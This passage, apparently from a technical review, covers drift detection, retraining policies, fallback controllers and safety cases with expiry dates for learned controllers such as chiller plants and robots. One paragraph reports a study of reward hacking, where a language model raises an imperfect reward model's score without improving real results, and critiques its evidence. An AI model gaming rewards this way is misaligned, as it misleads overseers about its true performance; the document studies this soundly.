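The diagnosis can be wrong when two things change at once. If the chillers foul during an unusually hot summer, both monitors respond, and WATCH attributes the alarm to the weather. An inaccurate classifier can also cause an alarm, because the false-alarm guarantee holds only if the weights are correct.

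Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on a harmless shift in data from a US survey of medical spending. After 500 cases, they changed the mix of people in a way that made the model's prediction intervals more reliable. A standard conformal martingale raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. On photographs with artificial changes in brightness, WATCH raised no alarm at the milder levels but did at the strongest.

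They also measured the delay before an alarm for harmful concept shifts on three datasets, limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. The table gives the average delay in number of cases.

| Dataset | WATCH | Standard conformal martingale | Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconducting materials | 173 | 170 | 803 |

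The weighting therefore reduces unnecessary alarms but does not speed up detection. Much of the advantage over Podkopaev and Ramdas disappears under a weaker guarantee, which requires an average of at least 20,000 cases before a false alarm. The detection delays are then 102 cases against 111 for medical spending, 156 against 154 for bicycle hire, and 143 against 193 for superconductors. At one outcome every 15 minutes, 190 cases take about two days.

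Prinster and colleagues later corrected their general theorem by adding a missing condition. The next observation can depend on which observations came before it, but not on their order. Their experiments meet this condition, but raw readings from a cooling plant do not, because the next temperature depends mostly on the latest one.

### How long it takes to rule out a rare failure

Counting failures works only if there are enough of them to count. Suppose operators want to show, with 95% confidence, that the risk of failure is below 1 in 10,000 per step. They need so many steps without a failure that a system with exactly that risk would have at most a 5% chance of getting through them:

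> (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 29,956

At one step every five minutes, operators would need 104 days without a failure to show that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 per step. A single failure during the trial raises the requirement to about 47,400 steps, or 165 days. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per step is not especially low, since it adds up to 2.8% per day. To show that the risk is below 1 in 100,000 per step, operators would need 1,040 days without a failure.

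The calculation assumes that the steps are independent. If conditions hardly change within two hours, the 24 steps in that period may provide little more evidence than one. In the worst case, the 104 days become almost seven years.

It also assumes that the risk stays constant, and 104 days is long enough for a season to change or dust to build up. If the risk rises to 0.001 three days before the end of the trial, there is a 42% chance that those three days pass without a failure. The operators would then certify a server room with a 25% chance of overheating a server each day.

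Ten identical server rooms could complete the trial in 10.4 days, but only if they are in the same condition. Operators can also count near misses, such as a cabinet coming within two degrees of its limit. If near misses are 100 times as common as failures, operators gather evidence about them 100 times as fast. To infer the risk of failure from near misses, operators must assume that the ratio of near misses to failures has not changed, but whatever changed the dynamics may have changed that ratio too.

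### When outcomes arrive late

Podkopaev and Ramdas's method accepts outcomes that arrive in delayed batches, but the delay also postpones the alarm. If a monitor needs 200 cases after a change and a hospital has 20 a day, the alarm takes ten days. If doctors need another 30 days to confirm each diagnosis, the alarm takes 40 days.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of true outcomes required. Another model guesses the missing ones, and a small sample of true outcomes corrects for its mistakes. Suppose the guesses imply an error rate of 12% on the cases without known outcomes. On the cases with known outcomes, the guesses imply 10% and the truth is 18%. The estimate is then

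> 12% + (18% − 10%) = 20%

This estimate is correct on average however bad the guesses are, although better guesses make it less noisy. In the image experiment, with one true outcome for every 15 guesses, the error rate passed the permitted limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, using only the true outcomes, did so at about step 800. A method that used no true outcomes never raised an alarm. The improvement is modest, and the experiment allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm. The correction also needs true outcomes from the current period, because month-old outcomes correct for last month's mistakes.

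Some methods don't need new outcomes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes monitoring disagreement between models on new inputs, with a guarantee that depends on assumptions about how the world changes. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues apply the observed change to old cases with known outcomes and measure the model's performance on them. They simulate population changes separately from data pipeline faults, because both can shift the inputs in the same way but need different repairs. Neither approach can detect a change that leaves the inputs the same, such as the dust in the server room.

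### When the policy prevents the outcome it predicted

Operators sometimes can't see what would have happened, because somebody acted on the prediction. Suppose a sepsis model raises an alert for 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. Nurses treat all 100 early and prevent 20 cases. The records then show 10 cases among the 100 alerts, so the share of correct alerts appears to be 10% instead of 30%, and it would appear even lower if the treatment worked better.

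The same problem can make a bad policy look safe. If the building's own control system overrides a dangerous command, the log shows normal temperatures. A monitor that counts only temperatures outside the limits misses the dangerous command, so operators should count every override as a failure of the policy.

For a controller, operators can detect some of these changes by using a model to predict the next state from the current state and the action taken, then comparing the prediction with the result. But they get no new evidence about actions the policy avoids. If the policy always starts the second chiller at 11 °C, operators can't learn from the log whether one chiller would have been enough.

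Operators can find out directly only by withholding the intervention at random in some cases. The study of medical interns did this by sending activity messages in only a quarter of the weeks, which was acceptable because missing a message was unlikely to harm anyone. But a hospital can't withhold treatment from patients with suspected sepsis to check whether its model still works.

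## When should a policy be retrained, and does that restore the guarantee?

When the world changes, the obvious response is to train a new policy on newer data. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes periodic retraining, which follows a schedule, from informed retraining, which starts when a drift detector raises an alarm. Other methods also weigh the resources needed for retraining against the harm of keeping an outdated model.

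### Schedules and alarms

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared three rules for deciding when to retrain a simple linear classifier. One retrained at fixed intervals, one when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and one when a detector called ADWIN raised an alarm. ADWIN compares older and newer errors and reports a change when they differ by more than chance would explain. Each simulated stream had 10,000 cases, with a change starting halfway, and each rule could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. A new model took 11 to 520 steps to train and deploy, during which the old one stayed in use. The table gives the average accuracy after the change for models that stayed frozen between retrainings.

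| Rule | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule clearly did better than the alarms when the change was sudden or gradual. When the change was recurring, with conditions switching back and forth every 1,000 steps, the alarms did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

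The threshold rule reacted to noise and used most of its budget before the change. ADWIN had the opposite problem when the change was gradual, using only 30% of its budget. Slow deployment can also make a system miss scheduled retrainings. If retraining takes 520 steps and is scheduled every 500, the system has to skip every second one.

The alarm threshold may have been part of the problem because it was too low for frozen models. Dasari set it at an error rate of 27%, just above the 23.8% measured before the change. That is close to the error rate of models that also learned from every new case, but frozen models on the fixed schedule still had error rates of about 30% after a sudden or gradual change.

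When the model learned from every new case, none of 54 comparisons showed that the retraining rule made a practically important difference. But these models received the correct answer immediately after each prediction. A controller that changes at every step also has no fixed version for engineers to check before deployment.

Drift alarms can work better in other settings. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) covers models that forecast the load on computer systems. Retraining after drift alarms happened about half as often as monthly retraining, and accuracy improved for some machines and got worse for others.

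### Weighing the costs

Suppose it costs €400 to retrain the chiller policy, including the engineers' time for testing, and each day since the last retraining adds €2 to the plant's daily electricity bill. If the engineers retrain every n days, the extra electricity costs about €n a day on average, so

> average daily cost = 400/n + n

This is lowest at n = 20, where it is €40. In general, the best retraining interval is √(2c/g), where c is the cost of retraining and g is the daily growth in waste.

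Now suppose a drift alarm goes off once the waste reaches €10 a day, which happens after five days.

| Cost of retraining | Best interval | Daily cost at the best interval | Daily cost with the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4 | 2 days | €4 | €5.80 |
| €400 | 20 days | €40 | €85 |
| €10,000 | 100 days | €200 | €2,005 |

The alarm depends only on the size of the change, so it leads to far too much retraining when retraining takes a lot of resources, and slightly too little when it takes few.

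*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) introduces CARA, a method that takes cost into account when deciding whether to retrain. CARA estimates the cost of keeping an old model from its mistakes on recent data, giving most weight to mistakes on cases similar to those it now has to predict. For a model that predicts property prices, the estimated cost stays low if prices have changed only for studio flats and customers ask only about mansions. CARA then subtracts the same quantity calculated on the old training data, because retraining can't remove errors that were there from the start.

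One version of CARA retrains when this cost passes a threshold, another when the total cost since the last retraining passes a threshold, and a third at fixed intervals. Each uses the threshold or interval that would have given the lowest cost on past data.

On Australian electricity-price data, the threshold version of CARA retrained 2.4 times on average, and its total cost was 8% above that of the best schedule in hindsight. ADWIN retrained 20 times, and its total cost was 286% above the best schedule's, compared with only 17% for never retraining. On flight delays, CARA retrained slightly more often than ADWIN, but its total cost was 6% above the best schedule's, compared with 86% for ADWIN. CARA retrained more often when the cost of retraining was lower.

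Mahadevan and Mathioudakis write that CARA is also more accurate than the drift detectors. Their averages don't support this for the threshold version, which was 68% accurate on the electricity data, compared with 72% for ADWIN.

### Forecasting the value of a new model

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, object that CARA assumes the data hardly change from one batch to the next. They define the cost to minimise as

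> α · (number of retrainings) + sum of the error rates at all steps

Here α is the price of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one step wrong. Their method, UPF, works as follows:

1. Collect the error rates of past models on the data that arrived after their training.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts a model's error rate from when it was trained, when it is used, the time between the two, and measures of how much the data have shifted. This also gives forecasts for models that nobody has trained yet.
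3. Treat each forecast as a range of possible values, and estimate the total cost up to the end of the planning period, once with retraining now and once without.
4. Retrain if the 95th percentile of the total cost is lower with retraining.
5. Repeat at the next step with the new error rates.

For example, suppose the old model's forecast error rates for the next four steps are 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45, which add up to 1.50. A new model's error rates would be 0.20, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.26, which add up to 0.92. If we ignore uncertainty, UPF retrains when α is 0.5, because 0.5 + 0.92 = 1.42 is below 1.50. It keeps the old model when α is 0.9, because 0.9 + 0.92 = 1.82 is above 1.50.

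The table shows the results on the electricity data.

| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Cost | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| CARA | 0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Best in hindsight | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

ADWIN retrained equally often at both retraining costs, which was too often at one and too rarely at the other. Across all retraining costs, UPF had the lowest total cost on six of the seven datasets, though some of the differences were tiny. CARA did slightly better on the seventh, flight delays. All seven datasets were classification tasks, and UPF needs a record of several past models.

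A safety case needs a limit on risk as well as an estimate of what the risk costs. Suppose each day since the last retraining also adds 0.00001 to the daily chance of freezing a chiller, which would cost €200,000. The expected daily cost then grows by another €2 each day, so the best interval in the first example falls from 20 days to 14. But if the owner accepts at most 0.0001 of added daily risk, the engineers have to retrain by day 10, whatever it costs. These intervals are valid only if retraining removes the added risk, and whether it does depends on the new policy's training data.

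### Which records to keep

Engineers can train on a sliding window of recent data or on the full history. With a 30-day window, records from before a change are gone within a month, but a policy trained in December has no summer data. With a full two-year history, new records make up only 4% of the data a month after the change.

*Adapting to Change* (Raisch, Langtry and colleagues, 2025) tested several compromises on simulated family houses, using models that predict indoor temperature an hour ahead. The paper's own method, Seasonal Memory Learning, updates the model every month with data from the latest month and from three months around the same date a year earlier. Its error was 28.1% lower than that of a model that was never updated. In houses that got better insulation or new occupants, the error was 34.9% lower. Much of the benefit probably comes from having more data, because most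 of the benefit appears even in houses that never changed.

The method still mixes old and new dynamics. After a house gets new insulation, three quarters of the data for each of the next eleven monthly updates come from before the work. Raisch and colleagues also tested a variant of another method that discards all data from before a known event. This variant avoids the mixture, but someone has to record the event. If the insulation was installed in April, the remaining data also include no winter until the following winter.

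A short window also weakens the evidence for safety. Thirty days without overheating in the server room rule out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 9.5% per day. If engineers discard the old log every month, this limit never gets lower.

*A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for Control of Smart Buildings* (2020) describes updating a model of the building and then the controller, without starting from scratch. This saves computing time, but engineers still have to choose which records describe the building as it is now.

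### Why later logs contain fewer choices

The deployed policy produces the new data, so the new log contains mainly that policy's own choices. Suppose the chiller operators ran one chiller in 80% of their decisions on mild afternoons and two chillers in the other 20%. Running one chiller uses less electricity, so each retraining multiplies the odds of that choice by four. The engineers train each policy only on 1,000 such decisions by the previous policy.

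| Who produced the log | One chiller | Two chillers | Penalty 1/√n for two chillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 800 | 200 | 0.07 |
| First policy | 941 | 59 | 0.13 |
| Second policy | 985 | 15 | 0.26 |
| Third policy | 996 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Fourth policy | 999 | 1 | 1.00 |

By the third policy, running two chillers accounts for only 0.4% of the choices, so a support constraint with a threshold of 1% would rule it out. A pessimistic algorithm would abandon it even faster, because its penalty grows as the records disappear. If the first chiller then fouls and can't provide enough cooling alone, both chillers must run, but the new policy's training data contains almost no examples of that. The operators' 200 records could help if the engineers kept them, but those records date from when both chillers were clean.

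*Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (Haddouche, 2025) notes that practitioners commonly update and redeploy policies repeatedly, while theory has mostly studied learning from a single log.

The usual remedy is exploration, which means giving every action some minimum probability. *Policy Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) assumes a minimum that may fall over time but must stay above zero, and requires the system to record the probability of every action it takes. With a minimum of 5%, each log in the example would contain about 50 decisions to run two chillers. If each of those decisions wastes €3 of electricity, exploration costs €150 per 1,000 decisions.

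Exploration is far harder to justify when the untested action may be dangerous. Suppose instead that the policy always runs two chillers, and each attempt to run only one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of overheating the server room. Fifty attempts carry a 4.9% risk of at least one overheating. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, engineers would need 2,995 attempts without overheating. If the risk is exactly 1 in 1,000, that many attempts would overheat the room about three times on average.

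*Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (2021) describes the same conflict between the exploration needed to learn from logs and the safety constraints that limit it. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies how a company can choose its deployed recommendation policy so that the log helps evaluate later candidates while users still get good recommendations. In a plant, engineers can reduce the danger by exploring only within fixed limits, as BCOOLER did, or only when someone is there to intervene. But the new log will cover only what those restrictions allow.

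### SPIN: a test before each replacement

Choosing the right time and data doesn't guarantee that the new policy is better than the old one. SPIN, the algorithm by Chandak and colleagues that forecasts performance from past trends, therefore tests each candidate before replacing the current policy:

1. **Split the past episodes into training data and test data.** SPIN uses the training data to find a candidate and the test data only to check it.
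2. **Estimate how a policy would have performed in each past episode.** SPIN reweights the recorded rewards by probability ratios, as OPEN does.
3. **Forecast its performance.** SPIN fits a curve to the estimates and extends it to the future episode.
4. **Calculate a confidence interval.** SPIN measures how far each estimate lies from the curve, flips the signs of these deviations at random, adds them back to the curve and fits a new one. It repeats this many times. The spread of the resulting forecasts indicates how uncertain the original forecast is. This technique is called the wild bootstrap.
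5. **Choose a candidate.** SPIN searches for the policy whose forecast has the highest lower bound on the training data.
6. **Test the candidate.** On the test data, SPIN calculates a lower bound for the candidate and an upper bound for the current policy. It replaces the current policy only if the candidate's lower bound is higher.
7. **Run the chosen policy, collect more data and start again.**

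If the test gives the candidate a forecast of 52 with a lower bound of 48, and the current policy a forecast of 45 with an upper bound of 47, SPIN replaces the current policy because 48 is above 47. If the current policy's upper bound were 49, SPIN would keep it, even though the candidate's forecast is seven points higher. The test uses separate data because a search through many policies tends to find some that look good only by luck.

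In the recommender simulation, the ordinary safety test often failed under slow change, allowing the deployment of a policy that performed worse than the original safe one. SPIN's failure rate stayed close to the target of at most 5%.

| Method | No change | Slow change | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that assumes no change | 0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
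| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

Both the forecast and the test are necessary. SPIN's failure rate was slightly above the target at the higher speeds, and its confidence intervals are guaranteed to be correct only as the number of episodes approaches infinity. In an unchanging world, SPIN improved on the original policy by 0.62, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary method. In a second simulation, of insulin treatment for a patient whose insulin sensitivity changes, the two methods achieved similar improvements, but only SPIN kept the failure rate near the target.

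SPIN's guarantee depends on the two assumptions described earlier, that performance follows a smooth trend and that the deployed policy gives every action some minimum probability, even the dangerous ones. It has other limits too:

- **Outside causes only.** SPIN assumes that past actions don't affect how the world changes. It would misjudge the robot that wears out its own motors by running.
- **Noise in long episodes.** The probability ratios multiply over the steps. If a candidate makes each recorded action 10% more likely, the factor after a day of 96 steps is about 9,400, so a few days can dominate the estimate.
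- **Reused test data.** To save data, SPIN uses old test data again in later tests, so the tests are not independent. Chandak and colleagues found the resulting error negligible in their simulations.
- **Repeated updates.** The 5% applies to one update. If twelve monthly updates each had an independent 5% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 46%. A bad replacement also becomes the standard that the next candidate has to beat.

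### Newer methods

Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) propose a method called OPFV in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*. It estimates a policy's value on a future date mainly from records that share a feature with that date, such as the season or the day of the week, rather than by fitting a trend. If the year has eight equal seasons, OPFV uses an eighth of the log and gives each of those records eight times the weight. A regression model corrects for some of the remaining differences. Finer categories make the records more relevant but leave fewer of them.

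The team trained policies on a month of logs from a video app and estimated how they would have performed in the following month. The estimated ratio of watching time to video length averaged 1.67 for OPFV and 1.39 for the forecasting method that SPIN builds on. The standard deviation over ten runs was about 0.6 for both, so the difference is uncertain. OPFV needs a log that contains the right season and the right actions, and it has no test that a new policy must pass before deployment.

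*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) has such a test. The new policy follows the existing one wherever the learner abstains, and replaces it only if a lower confidence bound shows an improvement. In more than 2,000 synthetic trials, the error rate stayed at or below 5%. But the test compares values that do not depend on the date, so it doesn't forecast how either policy will perform after a change. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise defines a safe improvement in terms of one fixed decision process. It describes SPIBB, a method that keeps the existing policy's choices wherever data are scarce. SPIN's combination of a forecast and a held-out test is therefore still unusual.

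### Policies that adapt after deployment

Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that if a policy will keep learning after deployment, its offline training should prepare it to do so. The policy should retain information from deployment, keep trying uncertain actions that might be useful, and correct its mistakes. A policy that gives an action almost no probability may never learn that the action has become the best one.

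One suggested approach is Bayesian. The policy considers several possible worlds that fit the log and updates their probabilities as it acts. Suppose a controller starts with a 10% belief that a chiller is fouled. Slow cooling occurs in 80% of steps if the chiller is fouled and in 20% if it is clean. After one slow step the belief rises to 31%, and after two independent ones to 64%. The controller can then respond differently to the same reading without being retrained. But it can recognise only changes that its possible worlds include.

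Ada and colleagues' correction for sensor errors also adapts a policy without retraining it. In their simulations, the score of a policy with the correction fell gradually as the errors grew, while the score of one without it dropped steeply.

The proposal conflicts with the support-based safety argument because it deliberately leaves available some actions outside the dataset's support. Ni and colleagues accept that some conservatism may still be necessary and that staying close to the data suits high-stakes uses. Their paper contains no experiments, and they note that existing benchmarks rarely measure whether a policy can improve after deployment.

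*Pessimism's Paradox*, a small study by Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), suggests that strong conservatism could even make later adaptation more dangerous. They trained a language model on human preferences at three levels of conservatism, which set how closely it stayed to the original model. They then trained it further to earn high scores from an imperfect reward model, and compared those scores with its accuracy on maths problems. Their measure of the damage from reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving the real result, was 31.1 at the low level of conservatism, 43.0 at the middle level and 145.8 at the high level.

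The evidence for a causal link is weak:

- Three random values would appear in increasing order one time in six.
- The conservatism setting also controlled a penalty in the second phase, so the experiment changed two things at once.
- Sahoo and colleagues explain the effect by a loss of variety in the model's answers, but variety was almost the same at all three levels and rose slightly during the second phase at the highest.
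- Their proof shows that variety increases with conservatism, the reverse of what they set out to prove.
- The gap between the reward model's score and true performance was negative most of the time, which by their definition is the opposite of reward hacking. The damage measure counts only the positive parts.

The study gives engineers a reason to test adaptation separately, since a policy that is safe while frozen may become unsafe when it learns.

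### Which premises retraining renews

Retraining affects the five premises of the support-based safety argument differently.

| Premise | Effect of retraining on new data | Fresh evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded states were safe | None by itself | A search of the new log for unsafe states, overrides and hidden damage |
| A policy that stays inside the support exists | May become less likely to hold, if the log contains fewer choices | Records of the choices that the plant may need, such as running a second chiller |
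| The estimate of the support is correct | The old estimate no longer applies | A new estimate, checked on records kept out of training |
| The dynamics are unchanged | Renewed up to the newest record, if records from before the change are gone | Monitoring after deployment |
| Sensor readings mean what they meant | None, because the new policy learns from the same faulty readings | Calibration against a trusted instrument |

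Even data collected for retraining may no longer describe the plant by the time the new policy runs. If training and testing take two weeks, the newest record is two weeks old at deployment, and a technician may have cleaned the chillers since then. The new policy can also change the plant by acting differently from the policy that produced its data. Even if repeated retraining settles on a stable policy, that policy may be unsafe.

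## What should run after an alarm, and how should a safety case record its limits?

Retraining after an alarm may take two weeks, and the chillers have to run in the meantime. The usual solution is a fallback, a simpler controller that takes over when the learned policy is in doubt, as the old rules did for BCOOLER. But it may take over too late, or the change that set off the alarm may also affect the fallback.

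### A fallback plan at every step

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) considers robots that need a neural network to estimate their position from camera images. These estimates may be badly wrong in heavy rain, for example. The robot then has only a few reliable measurements, such as its speed, and can't continue its task with those alone.

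Their method builds on model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again. Fallback-Safe MPC makes two plans each time:

- The normal plan pursues the task and uses the network's estimates.
- The fallback plan uses only the reliable measurements. It must bring the robot into a recovery set within a fixed number of steps, despite any disturbance up to a known size. A recovery set is a group of safe states in which the robot can remain without its camera, such as standing in a field after landing.

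Both plans must start with the same action. If the controller plans at step 10 and the alarm goes off at step 11, the robot has already taken the first action of the fallback plan, so it continues with the rest instead of making a new plan from an estimate that may be wrong.

This requirement also restricts normal operation, because the controller may take only actions that leave a fallback available. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. It slowed down before the road and crossed only after it found a plan for landing safely on the other side without its camera. With a comparison controller that looked for a fallback plan only after the camera failed, the drone crashed on the road.

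### Calibrating the alarm

The fallback plan is safe only if the alarm goes off by the time the network's error first exceeds a chosen tolerance. The monitor uses an anomaly score, which tends to be high when images look unfamiliar. To set the alarm threshold, engineers make trial runs in the new conditions with equipment that measures the robot's true position. In each run, they record the score when the error first exceeds the tolerance.

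Suppose 99 runs contain such an error, and the engineers accept a 10% chance of missing the next one. They set the alarm threshold at the tenth-lowest of the 99 scores. If conditions stay the same, the score at the next failure is equally likely to take any of 100 ranks, and the monitor misses the failure only if its score is among the ten lowest.

The guarantee for a whole run is

> Pr(the robot stays within its limits) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − TV

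Here δ is the accepted chance of a miss and n is the number of recorded failures. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the conditions at the first failure differ between calibration and deployment. It is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any event defined by those conditions. With δ = 5% and n = 99, the guarantee is 94% if nothing has changed, but 74% if TV is 0.2.

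Sinha and colleagues state that the guarantee degrades if conditions shift after calibration, and that nobody can bound TV tightly without further assumptions. The formula has a term for change, but the engineers don't know what value to give it. The guarantee still requires conditions to stay the same, but only since the calibration runs, which can be much more recent than the training data.

Calibration also needs less data than training. In a simulation of an aircraft taxiing along a runway, the team trained the network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then calibrated the monitor with 100 runs in which the weather could turn bad. The fallback was to brake. In 900 further runs, the monitor stayed within the theoretical limit on missed failures, and it rarely raised a false alarm even when the permitted risk was 5%. With a permitted risk of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than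 80% of the runs in which the fallback stopped the aircraft would otherwise have ended in failure. But the test runs had the same mix of weather as the calibration runs, so the experiment did not test the monitor under a further change in conditions.

A 95% guarantee needs at least 20 recorded failures, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 100. With fewer, the monitor would have to raise the alarm all the time. This is awkward for a support-based safety argument, whose log is supposed to contain no failures. But these failures are wrong estimates rather than accidents, so engineers can collect them while a supervisor stands ready to trigger the fallback.

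### Taking over before harm occurs

After an alarm, a drone can land and an aircraft can stop, but a chiller plant has to keep cooling because the servers keep producing heat. Its recovery set might be the states in which both chillers are running and the water is cold. That set exists only if the chillers, in their present condition, can meet the demand. In a record heatwave with fouled chillers, the operators might also have to shut down some servers.

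The fallback also needs time. Suppose the water must stay below 12 °C, and it warms by 0.05 °C a minute when one chiller can't keep up. The monitor needs 30 minutes to raise an alarm, and the second chiller needs ten more to deliver cold water. The water warms by 2 °C in those 40 minutes, so the learned policy has to keep it below 10 °C. If scale buildup slows the second chiller so that it needs 30 minutes instead of ten, the water warms by 3 °C. A policy that still allows 10 °C could let the water reach 13 °C before the fallback takes effect.

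The running total of prediction errors described earlier took 11 hours on average to detect slight fouling. That's too slow for an emergency, so the plant also needs a direct limit on the water temperature. But the running total can warn engineers that the 10 °C limit is out of date.

A broken sensor can make both controllers fail. If the thermometer reads three degrees too high, the old rules will cool the water towards freezing, just as the learned policy did. Sinha and colleagues assume that the fallback measurements are always accurate. In a chiller plant, meeting that assumption might require a separate thermometer and a switch that stops the chiller near freezing, whichever controller is running.

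Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar arrangement, called a Simplex architecture, in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. A learned controller runs under a monitor, and a verified safe controller can take over. The safe controller's proof usually depends on a model of the machine, so it may no longer apply if the chillers have lost capacity since engineers built the model. The engineers therefore need fresh evidence for the fallback too, such as regular tests of how quickly the second chiller delivers cold water.

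Fallback-Safe MPC doesn't allow a return to normal operation after an alarm. In a plant, operators could require the learned policy to pass the same test a new policy must pass before they switch it back on.

### A safety case with expiry dates

A safety case argues that a system is safe to use in a particular setting, and links that claim step by step to evidence and assumptions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses a notation that breaks a main claim into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. It also lists defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine the evidence. "The chillers have fouled since the log was recorded" would be a defeater for the support-based argument.

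A short safety case for the chiller controller could start from this claim: *until 31 March, the learned controller and its fallback will keep the water between 4 and 12 °C.* The argument has four steps:

1. The water stayed between 4 and 12 °C throughout the log. The evidence is a search of the log.
2. The learned policy stays within the log's support. The evidence is a test on records that the engineers kept out of training.
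3. The plant still behaves as it did in the log.
4. If it stops doing so, the fallback takes over in time.

Only the claims about the present plant can go out of date, so the engineers assign a monitor, a threshold, an expiry date and an action to each premise behind those claims. The values below are invented.

| Premise | Monitor | Threshold | Expiry | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plant responds as it did in the log | Running total of errors in predicted water temperature | 4.8 °C | After 90 days, or at the next cleaning, repair or software revision | Switch to the old rules and look for the cause |
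| The thermometers are accurate | Comparison with a separate thermometer | 0.5 °C difference | 90 days after calibration | Apply the lower limit to the colder reading and the upper limit to the warmer one, then recalibrate |
| The log covers the current weather and demand | Outdoor temperature and cooling demand, checked together | No record within 2 °C and 50 kW | After a year, or when a new tenant moves in | Use the old rules until conditions are familiar again |
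| The policy does not overwork the chillers | Daily starts of the second chiller | Average of three over a week | At the yearly inspection | Leave the second chiller running |
| The fallback can take over in time | Test start of the second chiller | Ten minutes to deliver cold water | 30 days after the last test | Run both chillers and call a technician |

An expired premise triggers the same action as an alarm. The plant may still be safe on day 91, but the engineers no longer have current evidence for that. If the learned controller could keep running anyway, the expiry date would not limit its use.

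Expiry dates are most useful for changes that no monitor detects, such as dust building up in the server room. Suppose inspections of similar rooms show that dust doubles the risk of overheating every month. The daily risk starts at 0.29%, and the owner accepts at most 1%. The risk reaches that level after about 54 days, so somebody has to clean the servers before then, even if every reading looks normal.

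Zheng and colleagues recommend a similar record for the interfaces between a system's components. It states the conditions under which each component should work, such as sensor quality and weather, and engineers update it along with the model and its data. When a condition no longer holds, the component should report its output as unknown or degraded. Their paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test whether such records prevent accidents.

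### Updating failure estimates by situation

A safety case can also use evidence that arrives after deployment. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method that keeps separate estimates for different situations, such as clear days and foggy nights. One way to collect the evidence is to run a component in shadow mode, where it produces outputs but doesn't control anything. For each situation, CUBICS counts successes and failures and calculates

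> expected success rate = (successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2)
> uncertainty = 2 / (successes + failures + 2)

With no evidence, the expected rate is 50% and the uncertainty is 1. If the system assigns an 80% probability to rain, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. CUBICS then combines the estimates according to how often each situation occurs.

In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 steps, the estimates approached the true rates but remained more uncertain for rare situations. Herd and colleagues also tested a program that detects objects in traffic photographs. The table shows how well it found people.

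| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Foggy dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The detector works poorly in fog, which the overall figure doesn't show. When CUBICS combined the situations, the expected rate stayed at 65.3%, but the uncertainty was 21 times as high as in a single pooled count. Engineers could respond by testing the detector more in fog or by not using it there.

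The estimates for rare situations are sensitive to misfiled records, though. If the system mistakenly files 1% of the clear-day records under foggy dawn or dusk, the expected rate there rises from 25% to 51%. By Herd and colleagues' formula, the uncertainty also falls from 0.083 to 0.030, so the estimate becomes both wrong and more confident. They conclude that such mistakes mainly make the situations look more alike, but this example contradicts their claim that the mistakes do not produce overconfident estimates.

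Drift is a bigger problem. CUBICS assumes a constant failure rate within each situation and gives old and new evidence the same weight. Suppose a controller fails ten times in 10,000 steps, and then its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 5%. After 200 more steps with ten more failures, the method estimates a failure rate of

> (20 + 1) / (10,200 + 2) ≈ 0.2%

Using only the latest 200 steps would give 5.4%, which is close to the truth. But even 200 steps without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that old evidence can make the estimates overconfident, and suggest gradually discounting it as future work. For now, an engineer using CUBICS would need a separate drift monitor and a rule for when to discard old counts.

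### A safety case that depends on continued training

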